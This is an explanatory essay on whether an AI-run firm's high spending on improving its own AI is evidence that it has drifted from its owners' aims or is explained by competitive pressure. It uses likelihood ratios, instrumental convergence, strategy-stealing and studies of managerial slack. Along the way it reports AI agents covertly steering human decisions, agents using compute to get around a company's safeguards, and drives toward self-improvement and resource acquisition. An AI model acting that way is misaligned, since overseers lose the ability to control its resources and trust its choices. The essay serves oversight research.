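# Competitive pressure as an innocent explanation for high self-improvement spending by AI-run firms

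## What a high self-investment share could show, and when it shows nothing

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make the main decisions, including how to spend its money and computing power. No large company of this kind exists yet, but the leading AI developers are moving in that direction as they hand more of their own work to AI agents. The people such a firm ought to serve would need a way to tell whether it still serves them, and its spending is one place to look. A firm that puts most of its resources into making its own AI systems more capable may have begun to work for itself, or it may only be keeping up with its rivals.

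Suppose AI systems run a company that sells payroll software, and a board of human directors reads the accounts every quarter. The company puts 80% of its spending into improving its own AI. When the directors ask why, the systems reply that two competitors spend just as much, and that customers would leave within a year for whichever payroll product had the better AI. That could be true, but a company that had stopped working for its directors and pursued only its own growth would probably give the same answer.

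The company's *principals* are the people it ought to serve and answer to, here the directors and the owners who appointed them. (In other firms the principals might include a public body.) An AI-run firm that still pursues what its principals want is a *faithful firm*. A *drifted firm* has come to pursue its own growth, power or other aims instead. Both terms describe only a firm's aims, not how well it is run, how honest its books are or how good its payroll program is. An *overseer*, meaning anyone who checks the firm on the principals' behalf, such as a director, an auditor or a regulator, therefore has to infer drift from outward signs. The systems gave the board the *competitive-pressure explanation*, which is that rivals would force a faithful firm to the same high level of spending.

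A firm's *self-investment share* is its spending on improving its own AI systems divided by its total spending. It can be measured in money or in computing power, and the results can differ. Suppose that of the payroll company's $100, $70 buys computing time for training and experiments, $10 buys data and testing, $10 buys the computing time that customers use, and $10 covers everything else. In money, the share is 80%. In computing power, it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, if all computing time costs the same.

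*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that AI companies could track, and two of them come close to the self-investment share. One records how a company divides its computing power among training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI agents and outside customers, from which an overseer could work out the share in computing power. The other gives computing costs as a percentage of all research and development (R&D) spending. This differs from the share in money because it leaves out everything a firm spends outside R&D, so a company could score 90% on it while doing very little research. The share also depends on what counts as improvement. Chan and colleagues include safety and security research in AI R&D. An overseer who did the same could not use the share to distinguish a firm that spent heavily on making its systems easier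 to supervise from one that spent only on making them more powerful.

The paper also cautions that the split between internal and external use of AI could depend heavily on market dynamics and on what investors demand, which bears directly on the payroll company. Outsiders will struggle to get the figures, too. The paper rates data on computing power use as highly sensitive because they reveal a company's resources to its competitors, and it notes that in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing the computing power behind their initial training runs.

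### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

How much the directors should learn from the 80% depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a high share if the firm has drifted divided by the probability of a high share if the firm is faithful. Under the law of likelihood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* sets out, an observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio measures how strong the support is. The absolute size of the two probabilities does not matter, so even if a drifted firm would almost certainly spend 80% on itself, the 80% is no evidence of drift if a faithful firm would be just as likely to spend it.

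To get from the ratio to a probability of drift, the directors also need a starting estimate. Bayes' theorem then gives a simple rule:

odds of drift after the observation = odds of drift before it × likelihood ratio

A high self-investment share is stronger evidence of drift when a company has few rivals, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the directors put the chance of drift at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, before opening the accounts. Suppose also that a drifted firm would show a high share, above 70%, with probability 0.95. If the company has no serious rivals, a faithful firm in its place might show a high share with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75, so seeing a high share raises the odds to 4.75 to 9 and the chance of drift to about 35%. If the company faces heavy rivalry, a faithful firm might show a high share with probability 0.9. The ratio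 is then only about 1.06, and seeing a high share raises the chance of drift to about 10.5%.

The same calculation can be done with a thousand such firms, of which 100 have drifted and 900 are faithful. In either market, 95 of the drifted firms show a high share. Without serious rivals, 180 faithful firms also show one, so drifted firms make up 95 of the 275 high spenders, or about 35%. Under heavy rivalry, 810 faithful firms show a high share, so drifted firms make up only 95 of 905, or about 10%.

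| Market | Probability that a faithful firm shows a high share | Chance of drift after a high share | Chance of drift after a low share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No serious rivals | 0.2 | 35% | 0.7% |
| Directors think either market equally likely | 0.55 | 16% | 1.2% |
| Heavy rivalry | 0.9 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Both kinds of firm spend alike | 0.95 | 10% | 10% |

The row for undecided directors covers those who know that rivalry could explain the spending but not whether it does. Their estimate ends up at 16%, and it returns to 10% only if somebody shows that the firm's rivals really do leave it so little choice.

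"A high share proves nothing" can mean two things. The strict claim is that drifted and faithful firms show a high share equally often, so the likelihood ratio is exactly one. They must then show a low share equally often too, so an overseer who accepts this claim could not count it as evidence of faithfulness that a payroll company spent only 20% on its own AI. The weak claim is that the ratio is close to one, as it is under heavy rivalry in the table. A high share then raises the estimated probability of drift by only half a percentage point. A low share would be rare in such a market, at 95 firms in a thousand, but it would nearly halve the estimate, from 10% to 5.3%.

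The strict claim also requires the ratio to be one at every level of spending, since otherwise the share carries some information. The 70% cut was arbitrary, and drifted and faithful firms might pass it equally often but still differ above it, with the faithful ones bunched near 75% and the drifted ones near 95%.

An uninformative share leaves the directors with their initial estimate of 10%, which they may well find too high for a company that holds the pay records of thousands of people. The example also uses the same 10% for every market. If heavy competition itself makes firms more likely to drift, the initial estimate should be higher in a contested market, and the likelihood ratio of the share would not reveal this.

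Likelihoodists would object to the whole exercise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, these statisticians accept only likelihoods that a hypothesis fixes precisely, in the way that "this coin lands heads 65% of the time" fixes the chance of heads. "The firm has drifted" does not fix a precise likelihood, because it covers firms bent on growth, firms bent on power and firms with some aim that nobody has thought of, and each might budget differently. The 0.95 is therefore a judgement, an average over guesses about what kinds of drift are likely. Bayesians can work with such judgements, but two careful overseers could get different ratios from the same accounts.

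### How things stand in 2026

Observation cannot yet settle the matter, because there is no large AI-run firm whose budget anyone could study. There are only human-run developers in which AI does much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts the figure above 90% by November. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

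Pistillo and colleagues split the handover of AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it, and they find that decision-making is the least advanced. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" here means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August, but that people still set the research priorities and decide what to scale, pause or deploy. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents produce. So if one of these developers devotes most of its resources to better AI, people made that choice. Its accounts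 can show how rivalry affects a human-run firm, which is useful but indirect evidence about AI-run firms.

People may have less control over these decisions than their formal authority suggests. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people picked the option their AI agent covertly favoured 86% of the time, so a person who signs a budget may not be the one who decided it. They warn that an AI agent in charge of research direction could use computing power against the company's interests, for instance to improve its own hacking skills and get around the company's safeguards. They propose that companies report how much computing power their agents can allocate at their own discretion. Such reports would provide the closest figure yet to a self-investment share under AI control. They may matter soon, since the leading developers expect to fully automate AI research in 2027 or 2028.

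The businesses that AI systems run now are very small. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs, a start-up, installed the machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafés within about a year. Another start-up, Skyfall AI, plans to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it, according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. We may learn a good deal from these ventures about how AI systems set prices or handle suppliers, but a café does not train its own models, and a $1 million company could hardly compete to build better ones.

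That leaves economic theory, the record of human firms in technology races, the conduct of today's AI developers, and experiments with AI agents. The experiments can be suggestive. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), groups of agents working as consultancies and software teams scored higher on business goals than single agents but lower on ethics, even when every member was aligned to behave ethically. When some agents refused to take part in a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. So a firm might drift even if none of its AI systems, examined alone, had changed its aims. But the experiments scored proposals and software, and no agent had to choose between serving customers and improving itself, which is the choice the payroll company's directors need evidence about.

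### Three views and where they part

Hardly anyone has written specifically about the self-investment share of an AI-run firm. The arguments come from economists who study research races between human firms, AI theorists who ask what a very capable agent would try to acquire, and writers who worry about what competition does to human control in general, most of whom did not apply their work to a case like the payroll company. An argument that is sound for a drug maker or an abstract agent can fail for a firm whose budget an AI system writes.

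These arguments support three views of what the directors should conclude. The first is that an overseer can learn nothing from the share, since rivals push a faithful firm to the same spending that a drifted firm would choose. Its defenders can also appeal to *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as resources and greater ability. The second view is that a high share is still evidence of drift, though weaker evidence than it first appears. Its defenders doubt that rivalry often removes all of a firm's *slack*, the resources it can spend as it likes without rivals driving it out of its market. The third view is that the directors are asking the wrong question. If competitors in effect dictate the budget instead of the principals, humans can lose control of a firm that stays faithful throughout, so competitive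 pressure does not excuse the spending.

Which view is right depends largely on facts. One is how much spending rivalry forces, which decides whether 0.2 or 0.9 is the better guess for a faithful firm. Another is whether a drifted firm under the same pressure would put a different amount into its own AI or buy different things with the money, which bears on the 0.95. If the two probabilities turn out to be close, the directors will need evidence other than the share, so it also matters which other observations could distinguish a faithful firm under pressure from a drifted one.

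## The view that the share tells an overseer nothing

The sceptical view of the share generalises from the payroll company's reply to its board to AI-run firms as a whole. The case for it draws on theorists of AI, an economist writing in 1950 and an argument about colonising distant galaxies.

1. Greater ability and more resources would help with almost any aims that a firm might drift towards, so a drifted firm will put as much as it can into its own AI.
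2. Rivals will take the market from a firm that puts much less into its AI than they do.
3. A faithful firm without a market cannot serve its principals, so it has to keep up.
4. It is able to keep up, because whatever a drifted firm does to grow, a faithful firm of the same size can do too.
5. Its principals lose little by this, because the firm can serve them later with what it has gained.
6. A faithful firm will therefore put as much into its own AI as a drifted firm would.
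7. A high self-investment share is then equally probable from either kind of firm, and the likelihood ratio is one.

Step 1 is based on goals and would apply even to a firm with no competitors, while steps 2 to 6 are based on competition.

### Why a drifted firm would invest in itself

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One of his examples is a chess-playing robot. It has no interest in power as such, but a better algorithm would let it win more games, and more computers and energy would let it play more chess. Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that an improvement to a system's own software also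 keeps benefiting the system for the rest of its future.

Competitors add to the pressure. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Other agents can make money from such a person, so everyone has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. In ordinary competition, an agent suffers only for the weaknesses that others already exploit, but a system that can examine and rewrite itself has reason to look for all of them.

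The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* and limited the thesis to means that help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He discusses self-preservation, preserving one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. A firm that spends heavily on its own AI is buying cognitive enhancement, and probably some better technology too.

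Bostrom wrote that "an agent might prefer less knowledge and less intelligence" if having more takes time, effort, storage or processing, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. But he expected a rational agent to place "a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement" in at least one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, with the power to shape the future as it liked.

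A drifted payroll company might not be in that position. If it could rent a better model than it could train, it would already have that model's expert advice, and buying competitors might do more for its growth. But a modest aim would not necessarily keep its spending down. Bostrom points out that even an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, provided that doing so had no relevant downside. Other philosophers doubt the thesis itself. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* denies that an agent with randomly selected desires would be more likely than not to enhance its own mind.

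The thesis also covers faithful firms. Paying customers' staff correctly is also a goal, and better AI would help with it. Both kinds of firm should therefore want greater ability, but not necessarily the same amount. A faithful payroll company with no rivals might stop when the next improvement would cost its customers more than it was worth to them. Without competition, the argument doesn't show that a faithful firm would spend 80% on self-improvement.

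### Why a faithful firm would have to keep up

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets select firms by results. Firms that make losses disappear, and those that make profits survive whether they reasoned well, got lucky or had some quite different purpose. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer could infer where the petrol is, but not why anyone had chosen the road. The sceptic thinks an overseer who looks at the spending of surviving firms is in the same position. On this view, if they all put 80% into their own AI, the overseer can infer what the market requires but not what the firms' aims are.

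To survive, a company only has to do better than its actual competitors. In Alchian's comparison, the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". So selection does not require any particular share. If every payroll company put 20% into AI, a company at 20% could survive. If one of them went to 80% and won customers by it, the others would have to match it or leave the market. A single drifted company with a large budget could therefore drive up spending across a market in which every other firm was faithful.

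Shares could also converge through imitation, without any firm going under. When managers cannot tell what makes firms succeed, they copy whatever successful firms have in common, and Alchian listed "orthodox" accounting and operating ratios among the results. A faithful payroll company might spend 80% on self-improvement because its most successful rival does, even if 50% would have been enough to keep its customers. Its systems would be wrong to tell the board that competition had left the company no choice, but the share would still not be evidence of drift.

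Later economists found that market selection does not always favour firms that maximise profit, contrary to what Alchian's successors had hoped. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes an early model by Nelson and Winter in which firms grow out of their retained earnings, all have the same technology and face fixed prices. In that model, the firms that maximise profit grow fastest and take over. But when prices respond to firms' behaviour, a firm's relative profitability depends on who else is in the market, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. So a payroll company's survival does not prove that its spending was necessary, or even sensible.

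A result about investors gives the sceptic more support. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, an investor who saves at least as large a fraction of their wealth as anyone else, and spreads the savings according to the true probabilities, accumulates wealth fastest and can end up with all of it. Perfectly rational investors who prefer to consume more can be driven out. Dividends and price cuts are like consumption in that they leave a firm with less to invest. A faithful firm that was generous with them could therefore lose ground to a drifted firm that gave its owners nothing.

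*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm that has random earnings, decides how much to pay out, and fails when its capital runs out. To maximise the expected discounted value of its payouts, the firm should build up capital to a certain level and pay out everything above that. Its capital then never rises past that level, so a run of losses is certain to wipe it out eventually. A firm that pays out at a steady rate below its average earnings has some chance of surviving for ever. After a long time, most of the surviving firms are therefore ones that did not maximise the value of their payouts to investors.

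This supports the claim that survivors hold money back from their owners. But Dutta and Radner's survivors keep the money as a cushion against losses and are not racing against rivals, so it does not show that survivors must spend the money on AI. Economists have built separate models of contests to work out how much rivals make each other spend.

### Copying a rival and waiting for the reward

A faithful firm may be unable to keep up even if it has to. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to think it can, although he was writing about humanity's long-run future, not companies. Suppose that people whose AI systems do what they want control 99% of the world's resources, such as computers, land and minerals. An unaligned AI, one with aims of its own, controls the other 1% and finds the best plan it can for gaining more. The people can divide their resources into 99 parts,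 each as large as the unaligned AI's holding, and have their own systems follow the same plan with each part. Each of the hundred equal players can then expect about 1% of whatever there is to win, so the people can expect about 99%. They might do better still by cooperating, for instance to shut the unaligned AI down.

However, people cannot simply adopt the unaligned AI's plan, because it leads to the AI's own definite goal, and people do not yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano therefore supposed that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, people with similar resources could adapt its plan and gain about as much *flexible influence*, meaning influence useful for many different goals. They could then decide later what to do with it. He called this the *strategy-stealing assumption*.

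The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain symmetric games cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could use the same strategy. Christiano's setting is much less tidy. He drew on Jessica Taylor's results about coalitions, which hold only for a very specific type of game or for coalitions of a certain size that know the other players' strategies in advance, and AI companies keep many of their strategies secret.

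Money, computing power and capable AI are all forms of flexible influence for a company. A faithful payroll company could copy a drifted competitor's budget line by line and decide later what its principals should get out of it. It would need to be about as large as the competitor, since the assumption covers only groups of similar size. A small faithful company could copy the percentages of a much larger competitor, but 80% of a small budget would not buy the same AI.

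Carl Shulman, who also writes about advanced AI, had considered in 2012 how much the principals would lose by waiting, but on a far larger scale. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can also spread at close to full speed if they put off making happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies within range.

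The Eudaimonians' probes would only need to carry an instruction to do this later, or to obey orders sent after them. Shulman suggested that the extra load might slow them by as little as a trillionth, which would leave them a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts after 10 billion light years. An outside observer would see almost no difference between the two expansions until they were over. Similarly, a payroll company's commitment to put the directors first once the race is won would use almost none of its budget, and its accounts would look like those of a competitor that had made no such commitment.

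Shulman's race has an end, because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel. Without that limit, he noted, even a tiny difference in speed would eventually be ruinous. Competition in AI has no known end point, so the payroll company might have as good a reason to postpone its dividends next year as it has now. Shulman also relied on digital copying with error correction to preserve the probes' instructions over billions of years. A firm that improves its own AI is deliberately rewriting the systems that hold its instructions, and could damage them. The economist Robin Hanson accepted that the strategy could work for a civilisation patient enough to first compete as hard as the rest, but he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

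### What has to be true of the payroll company

The conclusion that the share gives an overseer no information depends on three premises about the company and its market: its principals can wait, a faithful firm can copy a drifted one, and a firm that spends less will fail.

A faithful company that waits would postpone only dividends, lower prices and anything else that its principals value but that does not help it compete. It would still pay its customers' staff this month. A drifted company would have to do that too, or it would have no revenue to invest. Some owners will not agree to wait. Christiano acknowledged that people may care less about the long term than an unaligned AI does, though he thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage and leave the contest otherwise unchanged. Even a one-time difference matters to an overseer, because if impatient owners would have made a faithful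 company pay dividends, and this company pays none, the share is some evidence of drift.

Christiano examined the premise about copying more closely than the others, and he listed eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail. The most basic is that alignment may remain unsolved. If nobody knows how to build highly capable AI that stays faithful, an unaligned system will have an advantage in thinking that people cannot copy. Another is that humans are fragile. An unaligned AI could threaten to kill people, who might have no equally effective threat to make in return. In later discussion, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

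Critics have stressed the practical handicaps that people face. People quarrel among themselves and keep to laws and customs that an unaligned AI could ignore, and their AI systems may be less capable because they act cautiously and wait for human approval. Some of these critics conclude that the assumption is more or less false. Wei Dai, who debated it with Christiano, argued that obedience conflicts with success because an AI that respects its users' short-term wishes will also respect their mistakes, which an unaligned AI could exploit. Christiano replied that he meant wishes such as "make me money" and staying in control of it, not an instruction to start a car company.

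A faithful payroll company could therefore copy its rivals most easily if its directors had set only broad aims and left the budget to the AI systems. If the directors approve each project themselves, the company may fall behind. So the competitive-pressure explanation is most believable when the directors have delegated the most, which is also when they have the least direct knowledge of how the firm made its choices.

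A handicap need not lower a faithful firm's share. Suppose a drifted firm spends $70 of every $100 on training, and a faithful one spends the same $70 plus $10 on checking that each new model still follows the board's instructions. If the overseer counts the checks as improvement, the faithful firm has the higher share, and a high share is slight evidence that a firm is faithful. The gap could be smaller, though, because a drifted firm would also have reason to run checks. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to be very careful about changes that might alter their goals, whatever those goals are.

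The premise that low spenders go under implies only a minimum level of spending. If payroll companies need to put 60% into AI to survive, faithful and drifted firms will both spend at least 60%, but a drifted firm could spend 90%. Their budgets match only if the minimum takes up almost everything a firm can spare, or if the faithful firm also reinvests the rest because its principals are willing to wait.

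The argument from competition is in some tension with the argument from goals. Bostrom's clearest case for cognitive enhancement is an agent that could leave all its rivals behind. He warned that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, and that uncertainty about powerful rivals complicates the reasoning "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Rivalry could force the most spending in a crowded market, but a company there might have little hope of pulling ahead. The two arguments fit together best in a close race that one firm could still win outright.

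Directors who find this argument fairly convincing should still treat a high share as weak evidence of drift. Suppose they think each of the three premises is 90% likely to hold in their market, independently of the others, so all three hold with a probability of about 73%. In that case, a faithful firm shows a high share with probability 0.95, the same as a drifted firm. If any premise fails, suppose the faithful firm's probability drops to 0.2, as in a market without serious rivals. Overall, a faithful firm then shows a high share with a probability of about 0.75, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.27. The 80% share in the accounts therefore raises the directors' estimate of drift from 10% to about 12%.

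Selection could also change the estimate the directors should start from. Suppose again that 100 of a thousand firms have drifted, in a market where only high spenders survive. If half of the 900 faithful firms refuse to spend that much and go out of business, 450 faithful and 100 drifted firms remain. All of them have a high share, so the directors can't use it to tell drifted firms from faithful ones, but drifted firms now make up 18% of the market, up from 10%.

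## The view that a high share is still evidence of drift

People who hold the second view accept that rivalry forces some self-investment, but they think few faithful firms would fail if they did less of it. A payroll company with money to spare still chooses how to spend it, and a drifted company has more reason than a faithful one to spend it on itself. No large AI-run firm exists yet to test this, so the argument relies on what economists have learned about human managers who use their owners' money for their own ends.

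### Managers with more cash than good projects

The central idea is *free cash flow*, from *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986). It is the cash left over once a firm has funded every project that is worth more than it costs, after allowing for what investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk. Suppose the payroll company takes in $100 million more this year than it needs to run its service, and the projects that pass this test cost $60 million in total. The other $40 million is free cash flow. The owners would do better to receive it as a dividend, because they could earn more by investing it themselves than the company could.

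Jensen expected managers to spend free cash flow rather than pay it out to shareholders. Paying it out reduces the resources managers control, and so their power. It also means they must go back to investors the next time they want money, and investors ask questions that managers can avoid by funding projects internally. Growth also tends to raise managers' pay, and it creates new posts for the people they want to promote.

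AI systems running a company may not care about pay or promotion, but any system with its own aims would have a reason to keep control of resources and avoid scrutiny. Jensen cites a study of twelve large American firms by Gordon Donaldson, who concluded that their managers were trying to maximise the purchasing power they controlled rather than the value of the firm. Omohundro and Bostrom expect similar behaviour from AI agents.

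Oil companies were Jensen's main example. The price of crude rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which left the companies with plenty of cash just as falling consumption and rising costs meant that the industry ought to shrink, but they kept exploring. Estimates of the value of their finds ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. When an oil company announced that it would explore more, its share price tended to fall, although investors in other industrial firms welcomed news of higher investment. So investors took heavy spending as a bad sign in an industry that had run out of good projects, but not in general.

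Jensen thought competition would restrain managers in most established lines of business, but less so in new activities and in those that earn large *rents*, meaning returns above what the same resources could earn elsewhere. A firm whose AI was far better than its rivals' might well earn such rents. By contrast, a fast-growing firm with more good projects than cash has no free cash flow and has to keep going back to investors for money, and they can examine it each time. A high self-investment share at such a firm is much easier to reconcile with faithfulness.

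### General Motors and 431 other firms

Seven years later, Jensen (1993), in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems*, tried to measure what large firms had gained from their research and capital spending between 1980 and 1990. He compared each of 432 firms with a hypothetical version of itself that did no research and spent only enough on plant to cover depreciation. The hypothetical firm invested the rest at the same risk and earned 10% a year, so a dollar set aside at the end of 1980 would have become about $2.59 by the end of 1990. If the real firm ended up worth less than the hypothetical one, including those investments, Jensen counted the difference as a loss to the owners.

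The answer depends on what would have happened to a firm that stopped investing. Jensen tried three assumptions. In the one he preferred, the twin generates as much cash as the real firm until 1990 and then becomes worthless, apart from its savings. These are some of his results on that measure, in billions of dollars:

| Company | Research plus capital spending beyond depreciation, 1980–90 | Value of shares, end of 1990 | Gain or loss against the twin |
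| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Motors | 67.2 | 26.2 | −100.7 |
| IBM | 62.2 | 64.6 | −11.8 |
| Xerox | 9.8 | 3.2 | −8.4 |
| Merck | 7.2 | 34.8 | +28.0 |
| General Electric | 19.9 | 50.0 | +29.9 |

General Motors (GM) came last of the 432, with a loss of $90.0 billion or $115.2 billion under the other two assumptions. Jensen pointed out that Toyota and Honda together had a market value of $21.5 billion in 1985, so GM could have bought both with less than a third of the money. GM's board did not remove the chief executive until 1992, after the company had lost $6.5 billion in two years.

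Most firms did better than their twins. The median firm finished $200 million ahead, and Merck, which spent mainly on research, finished $28 billion ahead. Jensen's evidence of failure is the long tail of firms at the bottom, which he thought competent boards would have cut short. He also judged spending by its results, and an overseer who looks only at this year's self-investment share does not have those results.

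Correcting for some objections to the method would make the estimated losses larger. Jensen left out firms that failed during the decade, share prices rose unusually fast in those years, and he thought 10% was probably too low a rate for the early 1980s. But the value of a firm's shares also depends on what investors expect on the day they are valued, and Jensen admitted that the only simple remedy he had was to study a long period.

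A more serious problem is that GM could not have done what its twin did. A car maker that stopped doing research in 1980 would soon have been selling outdated cars, and could hardly have earned as much as the real GM for another ten years. Jensen knew that firms may need research to keep their position in the market, but his alternative measures allow for this only roughly. Other car makers also ranked low on his list. Ford came second to last, and the worst 35 firms included Chrysler and Honda, even though Jensen praised Honda for its low costs and high quality. Competitive pressure could explain this, because when all the firms in an industry must spend to keep up with one another, their efforts partly cancel out and they can all show poor returns.

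GM may also have been what this report calls faithful but incompetent, with managers who tried to serve the owners but did it badly. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) traces the company's decline largely to poor design, inferior quality and low productivity, and argues that GM failed to understand the competition it faced and could not respond effectively once it did.

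GM's history shows how long slack can last in a market with strong rivals. Its share of the American market fell from 62.6% in 1980 to 19.8% in 2009, the year it went bankrupt. Jensen called the discipline of product markets inevitable but slow, and in this case it took almost thirty years. The payroll company's systems say that customers would leave within a year, which implies that their market disciplines firms far faster than GM's did. That may be true of software, but the directors should ask for evidence.

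### Whether competition removes slack

Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, showed how rivals could take away a manager's slack without driving the firm out of business. Suppose the payroll company spends $100 to serve a customer and charges $105, and a new technique cuts the cost to $80. If no other company has the technique, the price can stay at $105, and the managers have $25 per customer to use as they like. If rivals have it too, those that maximise profit will expand and push the price down, perhaps to $85, which leaves the managers with $5.

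Competition limits slack only if enough of the rivals maximise profit. If drifted firms dominated the market and spent their savings on their own AI instead of winning customers with lower prices, they would leave one another plenty of slack. The result also depends on what managers want. In Hart's model, managers need a certain minimum income and place no value on more. Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, changed that assumption and found that competition can increase slack. Nobody knows which assumption would suit a drifted AI system.

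Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, found that competition has two opposing effects on managers' effort. It brings a firm closer to liquidation, so managers work harder to save it. But it also lowers profits, which may make it less worthwhile for owners to pay for good management. In one of his examples, managers work harder as the first competitors enter a monopolist's market, then slacken when competition becomes too intense. Similarly, if the payroll company's margins became very thin, its directors might decide that they could no longer afford to check the AI systems closely.

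Price competition of Hart's kind is also hard to reconcile with an 80% share. Of every $100 the payroll company spends, $80 goes on improving its AI. That $80 must come from investors or from customers who pay far more than the service costs to provide. A sceptic would answer that payroll companies compete through better AI rather than lower prices, so the $80 is what it costs to compete. That is possible, but the existence of rivals isn't enough to establish it, so it needs separate evidence.

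Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, looked for slack in real firms. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, typically by stopping a large new shareholder from merging with the firm or selling its assets for three to five years. Managers of badly run firms therefore had less reason to fear that a buyer would replace them. Each law applied to firms incorporated in that state, but most firms were headquartered elsewhere, so Giroud and Mueller could compare firms in the same industry and place, only some of which had gained protection.

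They measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in an industry. It is 0.5 for two equal firms and 0.1 for ten. Across 10,960 firms between 1976 and 1995, return on assets (operating income divided by total assets) fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points after a law passed. It fell by 1.5 points in the least competitive fifth of industries and by 0.1 points in the most competitive fifth.

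The results for competitive industries favour the sceptic, since weaker oversight there seems to have given managers almost nothing extra to waste. But the payroll company has only two serious competitors, so its market is concentrated by this index. The index does not measure how hard the three firms compete to improve their products, so it cannot show whether the company has slack.

The study also counts against Jensen's view that managers use their freedom to expand. Giroud and Mueller found no change in capital spending. Wages, input costs and overheads did rise, but only in uncompetitive industries, which suggests that managers wanted a quiet life and stopped haggling with suppliers and unions. If slack makes human managers lazy, a high self-investment share is not the sign of slack we would expect. But an AI system may not find haggling tiresome, in which case these managers are a poor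 guide to what it would do with slack.

Later researchers have questioned whether the laws changed much. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, point out that the laws' effect on a firm depended on other state laws, court decisions and the firm's own defences. Until 1982, 38 states had earlier laws that protected managers very strongly. Once Karpoff and Wittry accounted for such factors in a 2015 draft of the paper, the average fall in return on assets was no longer statistically significant, although some of the other takeover laws were associated with lower returns. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*, applied newer statistical methods and found little evidence of any consistent effect. One reason may be that firms could already fend off a bidder with a "poison pill", a plan that dilutes the bidder's stake.

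If the laws gave managers little new freedom, the tiny effect in competitive industries is weak evidence of the power of competition. *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices* (2011), also by Giroud and Mueller, compares weakly and strongly governed firms and again finds that weak governance is associated with worse performance only in uncompetitive industries. But firms largely choose their own governance, so this pattern could have other causes. On this evidence, competition probably reduces slack, but it is unclear how often it eliminates slack entirely.

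### What a plea of necessity is worth

Only a firm without slack can truthfully say that it had no choice. If rivals force payroll companies to put 60% of their spending into AI, a company at 80% can blame them for $60 of every $100 it spends but must explain the other $20 in some other way. It might say that the extra investment is profitable. That would be a good reason, and it is why slack is not the same as free cash flow. But it is a claim about returns, which the owners can assess and may reject.

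In the earlier example, the directors start with a 10% chance of drift. If they think there is a 70% chance that the company has slack, and treat slack like the absence of rivals, a high share raises their estimate to about 20%. If they also think that half of faithful firms with slack would have enough profitable projects to justify a high share, rather than the 20% assumed before, their estimate rises only to between 14% and 15%. In both cases a high share is still evidence of drift, and its strength depends on facts about the market that the directors can investigate.

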